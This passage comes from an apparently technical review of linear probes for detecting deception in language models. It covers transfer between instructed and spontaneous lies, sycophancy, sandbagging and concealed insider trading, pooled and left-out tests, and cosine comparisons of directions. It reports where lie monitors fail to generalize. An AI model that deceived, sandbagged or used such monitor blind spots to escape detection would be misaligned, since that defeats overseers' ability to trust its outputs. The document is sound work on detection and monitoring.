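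The score of 0.28 depends on which statements are labelled as lies. If the researchers had given that label to the false statements, the same probe would have scored about 0.72, so it seems to have learned a good deal about literal truth, but with the sign reversed. The 0.55 in the other direction may have a related cause. When a user asks for a fact, a false reply is both untrue and contrary to the request. A probe that relied on both features would get conflicting signals from the inverted data and could score near 0.5.

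A similar reversal may occur in a standard benchmark. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* tested a generic deception probe on MASK, a dataset that pressures models to lie, and found an AUROC of 0.374 on questions about known facts. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson who had to protect the company's reputation, and the probe flagged a truthful answer. The paper suggests that the probe may treat honesty as deceptive when a role calls for lying.

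The choice of layer may have widened the contrast in Ying and colleagues' matrix. They picked the layer, token rule and type of probe that transferred best among the five types of truth, which favors high scores among those types. In most of their models, transfer between truth and sycophancy peaked twice, once in the middle layers and once late, so another layer might have given sycophancy a better score. The datasets must have something in common despite the low cells, because a probe trained on all of them together did well on each.

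Ying and colleagues also tested whether chat training had separated sycophantic lying from the other types. Probes trained on the types of truth other than ethics had an AUROC on sycophantic lies of 0.74 in the base version of the 70B Llama and 0.62 in the chat version. In the 8B model, the AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.59. They conclude that chat training moves sycophantic lying away from other falsehoods. In the two Qwen models, however, the gap appeared only when they penalised large probe weights more heavily, so the conclusion depends partly on that setting.

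### Instructed and spontaneous deception

Luikham compared only two variants, but he examined their relationship in more ways. He distinguished fabrication (stating something false) from omission (leaving out something relevant). In his data for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a system prompt describes a scenario and a fact, and a user asks about the fact. In one instructed example, a delivery vehicle needed remote help to finish its route, and the prompt tells the model to use fabrication when asked whether the vehicle finished alone. The spontaneous prompts give the model a motive to deceive but no instruction to do so. Luikham also planned to study misleading framing but had trouble getting the model to produce it spontaneously.

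The table shows how well his probes separated honest from deceptive responses at layer 35, averaged over three splits of the data.

| Trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.934 | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.893 | 0.918 |

Transfer looks better from spontaneous to instructed deception (0.980) than in the other direction (0.893). Much of this difference comes from the test data, since even a probe trained on spontaneous deception scores only 0.934 when tested on it. Luikham therefore divides each transfer score by the score of a probe trained and tested on the target variant, which gives 0.980 and 0.956. These ratios slightly overstate transfer, because a probe that guessed at random would still get about 0.5. Counting only accuracy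 above 0.5, the probes keep 96% of the attainable score from spontaneous to instructed deception and 91% in the other direction.

A second problem instead shrinks the asymmetry, which would have been larger if every cell had used the same rule for choosing tokens. The probe that scored 0.893 was trained on activations at the last prompt token, while the other three were trained on activations from the response. Luikham reports that instructed probes transferred best when trained at the last prompt token.

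The results were much worse when probes trained on instructed responses had to sort spontaneous ones into fabrications, omissions and honest answers. They identified 99.5% of the honest answers but only 39.3% of the omissions and 16.4% of the fabrications. These figures average 52%, compared with 33% for guessing, although Luikham describes the result as no better than chance. The probes labelled far too many responses as honest, which could be partly due to a poor cut-off. Unlike the successful two-way probe, they were also trained on response tokens, so the finer labels may not be the only reason they failed. Probes trained on spontaneous responses sorted instructed ones well, correctly labelling 100% of fabrications, 92% of omissions and 94% of honest answers.

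The instructed and spontaneous directions partly overlapped. Over the response tokens, their cosine was 0.44 for omission and 0.52 for fabrication. The cosines rose when Luikham removed the direction that separates the two settings, which suggests that some of the mismatch came from the difference in setting.

He then used directions from the last prompt token to steer the model in layers 19 to 32. The scores below, from 0 to 100, are a judge's ratings of how deceptive the responses were.

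| Prompts | Behavior | No steering | Adding the instructed direction | Adding the spontaneous direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | Fabrication | 6 | 85 | 46 |
| Spontaneous | Omission | 50 | 76 | 88 |
| Told to be honest | Fabrication | 0 | 78 | 22 |
| Told to be honest | Omission | 1 | 82 | 81 |

For fabrication, the asymmetry seen in detection is reversed, with the instructed direction working better than the spontaneous one even on spontaneous prompts. Subtracting each direction gave a similar result. When the prompt told the model to fabricate, the instructed direction cut the score from 93 to 7, while the spontaneous one cut it only to 38. The pattern is weaker for omission, where the spontaneous direction had the larger effect on spontaneous prompts.

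Luikham suggests that directions taken from instructed deception have stronger effects because instructed deception is more explicit in the model's activations. He scaled all the directions to the same length, so differences in length can't explain the stronger effects. A direction taken at the end of an instruction to deceive may also partly encode the instruction itself. Adding it would then resemble giving the model that instruction, which would explain the strong steering without showing that spontaneous deception normally uses that direction.

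### Why transfer can be better in one direction

Noise alone can make the two cells for a pair of variants differ, so an asymmetry doesn't by itself show that one variant is more general than the other. Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck demonstrated this in *Generalization asymmetry in multivariate cross-classification* (2019). They simulated two sets of brain scans in which the same pattern distinguished two conditions, and varied only the noise. When one set was very noisy and the other fairly clean, training on the noisy set and testing on the clean one could be more than ten percentage points more accurate than the reverse. This happens because clean test data leave a wide gap between the classes, so even a badly tilted boundary can separate them, while a small tilt causes many errors in noisy test data.

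Luikham's detection results fit this account, since spontaneous deception was harder to detect and better to train on. He suggests that the noisier labels may also have helped the spontaneous probes by making them less reliant on features of the setting. The simulations had only 32 scans per set, far fewer than most probing studies use, so the size of the effect may not generalize.

Transfer can also be better in one direction than the other when both variants are equally noisy, if one variant adds something to a shared direction. In the earlier two-number example, ordinary lies differ from honest answers by (3, 4), and lies told to please differ by (7, 1), which is the same shift plus (4, −3). Suppose each number also varies randomly with a standard deviation of 2. For normally distributed scores, the AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where d is the gap between the two averages in standard deviations and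 Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Along (3, 4), the gap is 5 in both variants, so d is 2.5 and a probe in that direction has an AUROC of 0.96 on both. Along (7, 1), the gap is 7.1 for lies told to please but only 3.5 for ordinary lies, so the AUROCs are 0.99 and 0.89. The probe trained on ordinary lies transfers better because it contains only the shared part.

A misleading cue, such as traces of an instruction to deceive, acts like such an addition. Luikham's instructed probes may have relied on such a cue, since their perfect scores on their own variant suggest that the signal was very easy to detect.

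To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter can make the two diagonal cells equal, for example by flipping some labels in the cleaner dataset or adding noise to its activations, and then recompute the matrix. If the asymmetry remains, it is better evidence of an addition or a cue. Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck recommend reporting both directions of transfer and judging similarity by the better one. That is reasonable for testing whether the variants share anything, but it would be a poor rule for evaluating a monitor, which has to work in one particular direction.

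*Testing the generalization of neural representations* (Sandhaeger and Siegel, 2023) avoids the asymmetry by replacing accuracy with a measure of transfer that is the same in both directions, roughly the product of the two class differences. For differences of (3, 4) in one variant and (7, 1) in the other, transfer is 3 × 7 + 4 × 1 = 25. The same measure gives 25 within the first variant and 50 within the second. If the two differences pointed in the same direction, transfer would equal the geometric mean of these values, √(25 × 50) ≈ 35.4. It is only 71% of that, so the directions differ. A common alternative compares transfer with the smaller of the two within-variant values. Both numbers are 25 here, so the variants would wrongly appear identical. The geometric mean doesn't work for classification accuracy, because accuracy levels off near 100%.

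### What a high score supports

A high score in an off-diagonal cell shows that one direction separates positive from negative examples in both variants, but that direction may still not represent the concept. *Rift*, for example, reports a perfect matrix for lies from a single fiction game.

A larger matrix can make this problem easier to see. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* trained probes for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, evasion and forgery, on Gemma 2 9B. The training data for every probe used the beginnings of the same factual statements and differed only in the instruction to be honest or deceptive. Each type also had its own generated test set. The matching probe ranked in the top three on 8 of the 16 sets, compared with 3 expected by chance, and it beat a generic deception probe on 12. The probes therefore learned something about their own types.

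But in several columns of the matrix, almost every score was high. On evasion, the matching probe had an AUROC of 0.999, and many of the others also did well. The paper attributes this to a signal of deceptive intent that the probes partly share. An easy test set would produce the same pattern, and this one may have been easy because its deceptive examples all came from prompts that asked for deception. The scores of six probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, were also strongly correlated (0.84 to 0.97), which the paper takes as a sign that the 16 types draw on fewer than 16 directions. However, the correlations covered all the evaluation data at once, so differences between datasets may have contributed to them.

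Statistically significant transfer between variants is weak evidence that they share a representation. With 600 positive and 600 negative test examples, an AUROC of 0.55 is three standard errors above chance, but a probe with that score misses most of what a probe trained on the test variant would detect. Sandhaeger and Siegel give the same warning about brain recordings, where sensors blend signals from separate groups of neurons and can make unrelated patterns look similar. Researchers avoid that problem in language models because they read the activations directly, but weak transfer can still come from a weak cue present in both variants.

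Strong transfer also doesn't rule out variant-specific directions. The probe along (3, 4) scores 0.96 on both kinds of lie, even though lies told to please have an extra component. A matrix of high scores is therefore evidence that the variants share a readable direction, but not that they have only one.

### What a low score supports

A low cell shows that one particular probe failed, but a direction that works well on both variants may still exist. Suppose a model's activations consist of two numbers. Lies of types A and B both raise the first number by 1, and lies of type A also raise the second by 5. In type A, both numbers vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.2, so the best linear probe gives the second number five times as much weight as the first. In type B, the second number has nothing to do with lying and varies with a standard deviation of 3. That variation hides most of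 the effect of lying on the probe's score, and its AUROC on type B is 0.52. The first number alone would score above 0.999 on both types.

Yoo and Skapars found something similar in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a deception probe on role-playing scenarios and tested it on three other datasets. Its AUROC was 0.874 when the model denied insider trading under questioning, 0.706 when it concealed the trading in a report, and 0.606 for sandbagging, which is deliberately doing badly on a test. They then reduced each activation to 100 principal components, the directions along which the role-playing activations varied most. Probes trained on the target datasets using only these components scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the components contained information that could be used to detect deception in those datasets.

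The researchers then searched for components that would help the role-playing probe transfer. Starting with none, they kept adding whichever one most improved the score on the target dataset, while still fitting the probe's weights to role-playing alone. AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on the insider-trading report with about 15 components, and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging with about 14. They computed these scores on examples held out of the search, but the search itself used labels from the target dataset. The result therefore shows that the original probe missed directions that transfer much better, but it doesn't estimate how well a monitor would do on an unfamiliar kind of deception. Anyone repeating the search to find a shared direction should also check that the restricted probe still works on the role-playing data.

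A probe restricted to the components that the original probe relied on most transferred about as badly as the original. Yoo and Skapars did better by showing a language model the examples at each end of every component and asking it to rate how well the contrast would generalize. With the 19 highest-rated components and no target data, they reached 0.881 on the insider-trading report but only 0.662 on sandbagging.

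A low transfer score is more informative once the obvious reasons for failure have been ruled out. A probe trained on the target variant should score well on that variant, and the low transfer score should persist at other layers, with more varied training examples, and with cues balanced across the classes. If transfer is still near 0.5 in both directions, a monitor trained on one variant is unlikely to catch the other. The two variants may still share a direction that training on either one alone doesn't find.

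## Training one detector on all variants and testing it on one left out

A probe trained on several variants together, called a *pooled probe*, can find a shared direction that probes trained on single variants miss. In the last example, the probe trained on type A lies relied on the second number, which had nothing to do with lying in type B. If the training data had contained both types, that number would have predicted lying less reliably, and the probe would have relied more on the first. How to interpret a pooled probe's score depends on whether the training data also included the test variant.

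### Three tests that look alike

Suppose an experimenter has five variants of lying and wants to know whether the fifth shares a direction with the other four. There are three ways to test this:

- *Included test*: train one probe on all five variants and test it on fresh examples of the fifth.
- *Left-out test*: train one probe on the first four variants and test it on the fifth.
- *Restricted test*: train a separate probe on each of the first four variants. Use labelled examples of the fifth to find the best weighted sum of the four directions, then score that sum on fresh examples of the fifth.

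The restricted test uses labels from the fifth variant, but only to set four weights. It can therefore correct a probe whose sign is reversed, which the left-out test can't do.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each activation consists of five independent random numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1. Lies of the first variant raise the first number by 6, lies of the second raise the second number by 6, and so on. The five directions are at right angles, so the variants have nothing in common. A pooled probe trained on all five gives every number the same weight, and along the probe's direction, lies and honest answers in each variant are 6/√5 = 2.68 standard deviations apart.

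| Probe | AUROC on the fifth variant |
|---|---|
| Trained on the fifth variant alone | above 0.999 |
| Trained on any other single variant | 0.50 |
| Included test | 0.97 |
| Left-out test | 0.50 |
| Restricted test | 0.50 |

The pooled probe detects all five kinds of lie because its direction is a *superposition*, or sum, of unrelated directions. A single direction can therefore score well on every variant included in training even if the variants don't share a representation.

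The included test becomes more demanding as variants are added. With k unrelated variants, the gap shrinks to 6/√k, so the AUROC would be 0.91 for ten variants and 0.75 for 40. No other direction could do better on all of them at once. If one direction separated all five variants by 4 standard deviations instead of 2.68, their directions would have to overlap. This calculation is only a rough guide because it assumes equal noise in every direction, which real activations don't have.

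### Running the left-out test

1. Remove the test variant from the training data, along with any dataset that closely resembles it.
2. Choose the layer, token and probe settings by leaving out each of the training variants in turn. The test variant should play no part in these choices.
3. Train the pooled probe and a text-only classifier on the same data, and test both on the variant left out.
4. Repeat for every variant and report each score, because an average can hide a complete failure.
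5. Repeat with fewer training variants but the same total number of examples. If the variants share a direction, the left-out score should rise as variants are added. If their directions are unrelated, it should stay near 0.5.

Researchers can leave out a single dataset or a whole family of them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) did both in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. They collected 49 datasets of correct and incorrect answers, covering 17 tasks, and used eight of the datasets for testing. On the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model, a probe trained on one popular dataset, TruthfulQA, was 82% accurate on that dataset but only 54% accurate on the eight test datasets, where probes trained on pooled datasets were more accurate.

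| Pooled training data | Accuracy, trained probe | Accuracy, difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the test dataset's task | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| Other datasets from the same task added | 71.4% | 69.5% |
| All datasets, including the test dataset | 79.1% | 71.6% |

Only the first row leaves out the whole task, and its 69% accuracy is reasonable evidence that something transfers between tasks. Most of the trained probe's extra accuracy in the last row came from including the test dataset in training. Accuracy on XSum, a set of news summaries, fell from 90% to 66% when XSum was left out of training, even though another summary dataset remained. The probe had probably learned how XSum's false summaries differed from its true ones. The difference of means gained little from including the test dataset, perhaps because it is less able to fit such details.

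Accuracy on the left-out tasks generally rose as Liu and colleagues added training tasks, up to 14. Ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800, so the variety of tasks mattered more than the number of examples. However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote many of the wrong answers, and the detector may have picked up on their writing style. The detector also combined activations from several places in the model, so its success doesn't show that any single layer has a direction shared across tasks.

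### Why two variants are not enough

Suppose lies differ from honest answers by (3, 3) in one variant and by (3, −3) in another. We can say that the variants share the first number while the second changes sign, or that each variant has its own diagonal direction, unrelated to the other because the two are at right angles. Both descriptions fit the same data, and both predict that neither variant's probe will transfer to the other and that a pooled probe, which uses only the first number, will have an AUROC of 0.98 on both.

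A third variant can help to decide. The table gives three possibilities, with a third number added and a standard deviation of 1 throughout.

| Difference in the third variant | First variant's probe | Second variant's probe | Pooled probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 3) | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| (3, 3, 0) | above 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| (0, 0, 4.2) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the top row, both single-variant probes transfer and the pooled probe does better than either, as expected if the variants share the first number. In the middle row, the pooled probe succeeds only because the third variant repeats the first, so a left-out score should appear beside the scores of the single-variant probes. In the bottom row, the third variant has nothing in common with the others. The top row isn't conclusive either, because the third variant might happen to use both diagonal directions equally. Testing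 more variants would make that coincidence less likely.

Ablating the second number can also help show what both behaviors depend on, because it changes both original differences to (3, 0). If the behaviors depend only on the shared first number, they should stay the same. If they depend on the two diagonal directions, the signal along each direction falls by half, and both behaviors should weaken.

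The same ambiguity arises with negation. In *Truth Is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) proposed that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace. In their model, the activation for a statement is roughly μ + τt_G + τpt_P, where μ is the average activation for the statement's dataset, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction t_G represents truth in general, while the t_P term changes sign under negation. The difference between true and false statements is then 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. If t_G is (1.5, 0) and t_P is (0, 1.5), these differences are the (3, 3) and (3, −3) from the example.

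*Social Priors* (2026) fitted this model to statements about cities and translations in Qwen3-32B. The general direction had an AUROC of 1.0 on affirmative statements and 1.0 on negated ones. This is consistent with a shared truth direction, but a superposition of two strong, unrelated directions could score almost as well.

Marks and Tegmark's data contain a better test. In their 13-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on "larger than" statements failed on "smaller than" ones. But a probe trained on both kinds was almost perfect on a third kind, Spanish–English translations, where the wording did not predict whether a statement was true. This result favors a shared direction over a separate one for each kind of statement.

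### Do the results on truth conflict?

Two papers on pooled probes seem to reach opposite conclusions. Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their types of truth and lying, and it did about as well on each type as the best individual probe. They concluded that general truth directions exist. Azizian and colleagues concluded that models have several "geometries of truth" that can't be reconciled.

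Azizian and colleagues, who tried to detect whether a model's own answers were correct, ran all three tests on seven sets of questions. These are the results for their main model, Qwen 2.5 7B:

- In the included test, a probe trained on all seven sets did slightly worse than probes trained on the test set alone.
- In the left-out test, a probe trained on the other six sets did substantially worse.
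- In the restricted test, the best weighted sum of the other six directions also fell short.

They also trained a mixture of 16 small neural networks on six sets and tested it on the seventh. It did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six, even when they chose the mixture's settings using the test task.

Pooled probes did well on the included test in both papers. Azizian and colleagues found failures only in the other two tests. Ying and colleagues came closest to a left-out test when they applied probes trained on four types of truth to sycophantic lies. Those probes transferred poorly in the chat models, which also suggests that a pooled probe can miss a variant absent from its training data.

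Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be superpositions of specific ones, which could explain some of the success they report. The five types of truth must share something, since most transferred well to one another. But if truth, sycophantic lying and expectation-inverted lying had unrelated directions, each with a gap of 6 standard deviations, a pooled probe would still have an AUROC of 0.99 on all three.

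The failures in Azizian and colleagues' tests don't prove that nothing is shared either. The restricted test can miss a shared direction if every probe also relies heavily on something specific to its own variant. Suppose lies in six variants all raise the first number by 1, as in the earlier example with types A and B. Lies in each variant also raise a number specific to that variant by 5, and that number varies widely in the other variants. On a seventh variant, where lies raise only the first number, the best weighted sum of the six probes has an AUROC of about 0.55. A pooled probe trained on the same six variants would score above 0.99, because each variant-specific number is mostly noise in the pooled data.

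The failed left-out test is therefore stronger evidence against a shared direction than the failed restricted test. Azizian and colleagues' other argument is weaker. Adding up the weights of the seven individual probes worked about as well as pooled training, and they say that overlapping directions would have interfered with one another. But the result fits both shared and unrelated directions, because only opposing probes interfere when added, while probes that point the same way reinforce each other.

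A left-out test can also fail because the probe learned cues specific to the training datasets, such as the length of correct answers. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to remove such cues in experiments on three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. They added the word "True" or "False" to the end of each model's answer and trained a probe to tell whether that word correctly judged the answer. Each answer was equally likely to get the right or wrong word, so its length or style alone couldn't predict the label.

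The researchers trained only on trivia questions and tested on two other sets of questions. The new probes beat ordinary correctness probes in five of six comparisons, with the largest improvement raising the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.65. But the new probes were small neural networks, which might have combined an answer's length with the added word. They also read the activations at a different token from the ordinary probes, so the labels may not explain the whole improvement. Linear probes are less able to combine such cues, and the linear probe that did best in training had AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.70 on the new questions. Some information about correctness therefore seems to transfer, but not enough for a reliable monitor.

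### One detector or several

If variants share a strong direction, one detector can replace several. Otherwise, a pooled detector can miss many cases even when its AUROC is high. In the example with five unrelated directions, the pooled probe has an AUROC of 0.97 but would catch only 64% of lies if false alarms were limited to 1% of honest answers. Five separate detectors, each limited to 0.2% false alarms, would catch more than 99%. Neither approach would catch a sixth kind of lie with its own direction.

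*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* recommends matching probes to the expected threat. Across ten datasets, the best single probe beat a generic deception probe by an average of 0.032, and matched probes beat it by 0.108. These gains are not directly comparable, because the researchers chose the single probe using 150 examples from three of the datasets but chose each matched probe by its score on the test data itself.

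Choosing the best of many probes by their test scores overstates the gain. Suppose 16 probes are equally good, and each measured AUROC has a standard error of 0.04, roughly what 100 positive and 100 negative examples would give. If the errors were independent, the highest measured AUROC would be about 0.07 too high. The probes share test examples, so their errors are probably correlated, which would make the overstatement smaller.

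To check their choices, the researchers split each dataset in half and chose the best probe on one half. That probe also ranked first on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with 6% by chance. The matching is therefore partly real, but these ranks don't show how much of the 0.108 average gain would remain. One dataset, the MASK questions about known facts, had a gain of 0.323, while the other nine averaged about 0.08.

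The study also didn't test pooled training. Each probe was trained on one pair of honest and deceptive instructions, and no single pair worked best on every dataset. A probe trained on all the pairs together might have done better. Probes trained directly on examples from the test dataset had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Some of that accuracy may come from cues specific to each dataset, but it suggests that collecting examples of the expected behavior helps more than choosing an instruction that describes it.

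Another option is to train on one dataset but limit which components the probe can use. Yoo and Skapars found small sets of components that let probes transfer much better than the full activations did. Their searches selected 13, 7 and 14 of 100 components for the three target datasets, but only five components appeared in more than one selection. Random selections of the same sizes would share about 3.5 on average. This is little evidence that all kinds of deception share a common set of components, although a search can choose different components that carry similar information.

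In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) instead took their components from data separate from the training and test datasets. They had Llama 3.2-3B answer questions as deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a fact checker. They averaged the activations for each character and found the three directions along which the characters varied most. Probes using only these directions transferred better between most pairs of datasets than probes using the full activations, though some did worse on the dataset they were trained on. The sycophancy datasets formed two groups, and probes transferred well within each group but poorly between them. Most of these datasets had only 40 test examples, so a probe no better than chance could easily have an AUROC anywhere from 0.32 to 0.68. The overall pattern is therefore more reliable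 than any single score.

Lie detectors have performed poorly in tests on unfamiliar kinds of lie. Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues found that detectors did not generalize across the types of lie in Liars' Bench, their 2025 benchmark. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes some of these types, including a model claiming to be human, denying that it knows a user's gender, and giving wrong answers when a user seems to want help with a weapon.

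Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), working with Anthropic, reached a similar result in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to judge whether a response was a lie, training on half of their lie types and holding out the rest. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on those held out, barely better than asking the original model. These detectors were whole language models, so the result doesn't show whether the lies share a direction in the activations.

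Liu and colleagues found that more varied training data improved transfer, but combining more types of lie didn't help Hopkins and colleagues. The difference may come from the number of datasets, since Hopkins and colleagues had only 12 settings in which models lied. Labeling may also have contributed, because GPT-5's review of the examples changed about a quarter of the labels. Detectors mostly transferred between settings that were similar on the surface. For example, a detector trained on one kind of claimed inability also caught models that deliberately played bad chess, but detectors trained on factual lies didn't transfer to role-play.

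A monitor also needs a cut-off that works on unfamiliar data. Azizian and colleagues wanted their probes to accept at most 30% of a model's wrong answers on a task left out of training. The ordinary probes accepted 34% on average, but 69% or more in the worst fifth of cases. Setting the cut-off more cautiously reduced the average to 9%, but it also reduced the share of correct answers accepted from 52% to 24%.

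The left-out test is therefore useful for choosing which kind of monitor to build. If its scores are close to those of the included test, a single pooled detector is simpler and may catch some new variants. If they are near chance, separate detectors are better for known variants. Ying and colleagues recommend training on data as diverse as possible, but warn that new types of deception may still escape detection.

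## Comparing directions by angle and counting dimensions

Transfer tests compare how detectors perform on new data. Many studies also compare the directions, by measuring the angle between two of them or counting how many dimensions a set of them occupies. Both measurements take seconds once the directions have been computed, but they are hard to interpret alone because noise, the neutral examples and the list of variants can all change the results.

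### How large a cosine to expect by chance

The cosine of the angle between two directions u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching numbers and |u| is the length of u. For (3, 4) and (7, 1), this is 25 / (5 × 7.07), the cosine of 0.71 given earlier.

The directions should be differences between averages, not the averages themselves. In the table of six answers near the start, the average lie (4, 5) and the average honest answer (1, 1) have a cosine of 0.99 because both are on the same side of the origin. Subtracting one average from the other removes any offset they share.

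The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. In a model with 8,192 numbers per activation, the standard deviation is 0.011. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) counts a cosine as above chance if it exceeds 2/√d, which would be 0.022 here.

That threshold is often too low, because real activations vary mostly along a small number of directions. Ying and colleagues estimate that their data have fewer than 200 effective dimensions out of 8,192. Differences of means computed from noise would lie mostly within those dimensions, so their cosines would have a standard deviation of at least 1/√200, or 0.07. Shuffling the labels within each variant many times, and recomputing the cosine each time, gives a more realistic baseline. A cosine above this baseline shows that the directions share something,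 but it could be a topic or a prompt format.

### How noise lowers a cosine

A cosine of about 0.5, like the one Luikham found between the directions for instructed and uninstructed deception, is far above chance. It doesn't show that the two directions overlap only partly, because two estimates of the same direction can also have a cosine of 0.5.

Suppose each of the d numbers in an activation varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, and the averages for lies and honest answers are a distance D apart. An experimenter computes the difference of means from n examples of each class. Each average has an error variance of 1/n in every number, so the difference has 2/n. Over d numbers, these errors raise the expected squared length of the difference from D² to D² + 2d/n. Two estimates from separate examples have independent errors, so their product u · v is still D² on average. The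 expected cosine between them is therefore about

D² / (D² + 2d/n)

With d = 4,096, n = 32 and D = 16, D² and 2d/n both equal 256, so the cosine is 0.5. With ten times as many examples, it would be 0.91.

Each noisy estimate has a cosine of 0.71 with the true direction, so it would still separate the classes by about 11 standard deviations, with an AUROC of almost exactly 1. Two estimates of the same direction can therefore transfer almost perfectly even though the cosine between them is only moderate.

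Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, measured D for harmful and harmless prompts in Qwen2.5-1.5B and got values of 33 to 61, depending on the layer. Directions computed from two halves of the data, with 128 prompts per class in each half, had cosines of 0.978 to 0.994, within 0.001 of the formula's predictions. A subtler contrast would have a much lower ceiling. If D were 5, which is still enough for nearly perfect detection along the true direction, the same number of prompts would give a cosine of only 0.51.

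Even a cosine of 0.96 can reflect a real difference if directions computed from two halves of the same data agree more closely than that. Varshney compared the refusal direction in the original model with the one in a copy with weights rounded to 4 bits, and found a cosine of 0.9647. Within the rounded model, directions from two halves of the data had an average cosine of 0.9803, with a standard deviation of 0.0052. The cosine between the two models is about three standard deviations lower, so the rounding probably turned the direction slightly.

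Directions can look more stable than they are when they are compared with a direction from a larger sample that includes the same examples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) computed steering directions from subsets of 36 datasets and compared them with directions from 500 examples. For most datasets, the cosine was above 0.9 with 100 examples and above 0.95 with 150. But the subsets apparently came from the same 500 examples, and the larger sample is less noisy, both of which raise the cosine. If the errors behave as in the formula above, a cosine of 0.9 with the larger sample corresponds to only about 0.76 between directions from two separate sets of 100.

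Training can also find different directions for the same function when it starts from different random points. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), steering vectors trained this way had low cosines with one another. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most directions in activation space have no measurable effect on the output. This may explain the low cosines, since two vectors could differ greatly along those directions and still do the same thing.

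### How a reused neutral set raises a cosine

Researchers often compare several variants with one set of neutral examples, which can make unrelated directions look similar. Suppose the true directions for instructed lies and for lies told to please are at right angles, and an experimenter subtracts the same neutral average from both. Any error in that average then appears in both directions and adds d/n to their product. The expected cosine becomes

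(d/n) / (D² + 2d/n)

With the same numbers as before, this is 128/512, or 0.25. In 4,096 dimensions, that is 16 times the standard deviation for random directions, though the variants have nothing in common.

Using more neutral examples reduces this effect, and so does giving each variant its own neutral set. Neither helps if the neutral examples differ from all the variants in topic, length or format, because each direction will then include that difference, however much data the experimenter collects.

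*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) shows how large such effects can be in a speech model. It computed directions for emotions from recordings of ten speakers. When the directions came from separate groups of speakers, about a third of the apparent similarity between emotions disappeared. The direction for anger had a cosine of 0.65 with the direction for anger computed from other speakers, and 0.60 with the direction for surprise. Anger and surprise are therefore almost as similar as the noise and the change of speakers allow, although 0.60 alone would suggest only partial overlap. Sadness was clearly distinct, since its cosine across speaker groups was at least 0.58 higher than its cosine with any other emotion.

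### Measuring the ceiling and testing the difference

An experimenter can measure the ceiling for any pair of variants by splitting the data repeatedly.

1. Split each variant's examples at random into two halves, including its neutral examples. Keep all versions of a question in the same half.
2. Compute a direction in each half. The cosine between the two halves of variant A is its agreement with itself, c_A. Do the same for variant B.
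3. Compute the cosine between a half of A and a half of B that have no questions or neutral examples in common.
4. Repeat with about 100 random splits and average each cosine. For trained directions, also change the random starting point.
5. Compare the cosine between the variants with the ceiling, √(c_A × c_B).

If the halves of A agree at 0.5 and those of B at 0.8, the ceiling is 0.63. An observed cosine of 0.60 would give little reason to think the directions differ. An observed cosine of 0.30 would correspond to a true cosine of roughly 0.30/0.63 = 0.47. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses the same correction for correlations between noisy measurements. Dividing by a low ceiling magnifies every error, so collecting more data is better when the halves barely agree.

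Two directions can differ slightly even when their cosine is near the ceiling, and a *head-to-head classifier* may detect the difference. For each question, the experimenter subtracts the activation for the honest answer from the activation for the lie, which cancels much of what the question and prompt contribute. The experimenter then trains a classifier to tell the difference vectors for variant A from those for variant B, and tests it on new questions. An AUROC near 0.5 means the classifier found no difference in how the two kinds of lie change the activations relative to honest answers.

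The classifier would also succeed if the variants differed only in strength, so the experimenter should first divide each variant's differences by the length of their average. If each number in an activation has a standard deviation of 2, the classifier then reaches an AUROC of about 0.87 for average differences of (3, 4) and (7, 1), but 0.5 for (3, 4) and (6, 8), which differ only in length. A high AUROC doesn't show that the variants represent the concept differently, because the lies in one variant might just use more words.

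Some studies instead split two directions into a common part, their average, and a specific part, half their difference. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) shows that for directions of equal length with cosine c, the common part has (1 + c)/2 of the squared length. That is 90% for a cosine of 0.8 but still 50% for directions at right angles, so a large common part is not evidence of a shared representation.

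### Weighting the cosine by covariance

The plain cosine gives every number in an activation equal weight, including numbers that hardly vary and so barely affect a detector's scores. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers that vary independently, with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. The probes (1, 5) and (1, −5) rank examples almost identically, because nearly all the variation in their scores comes from the first number. But their plain cosine is −0.92, which makes them look almost opposite.

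The *covariance-weighted cosine*, also called the Mahalanobis cosine, allows for this:

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) × √(vᵀΣv))

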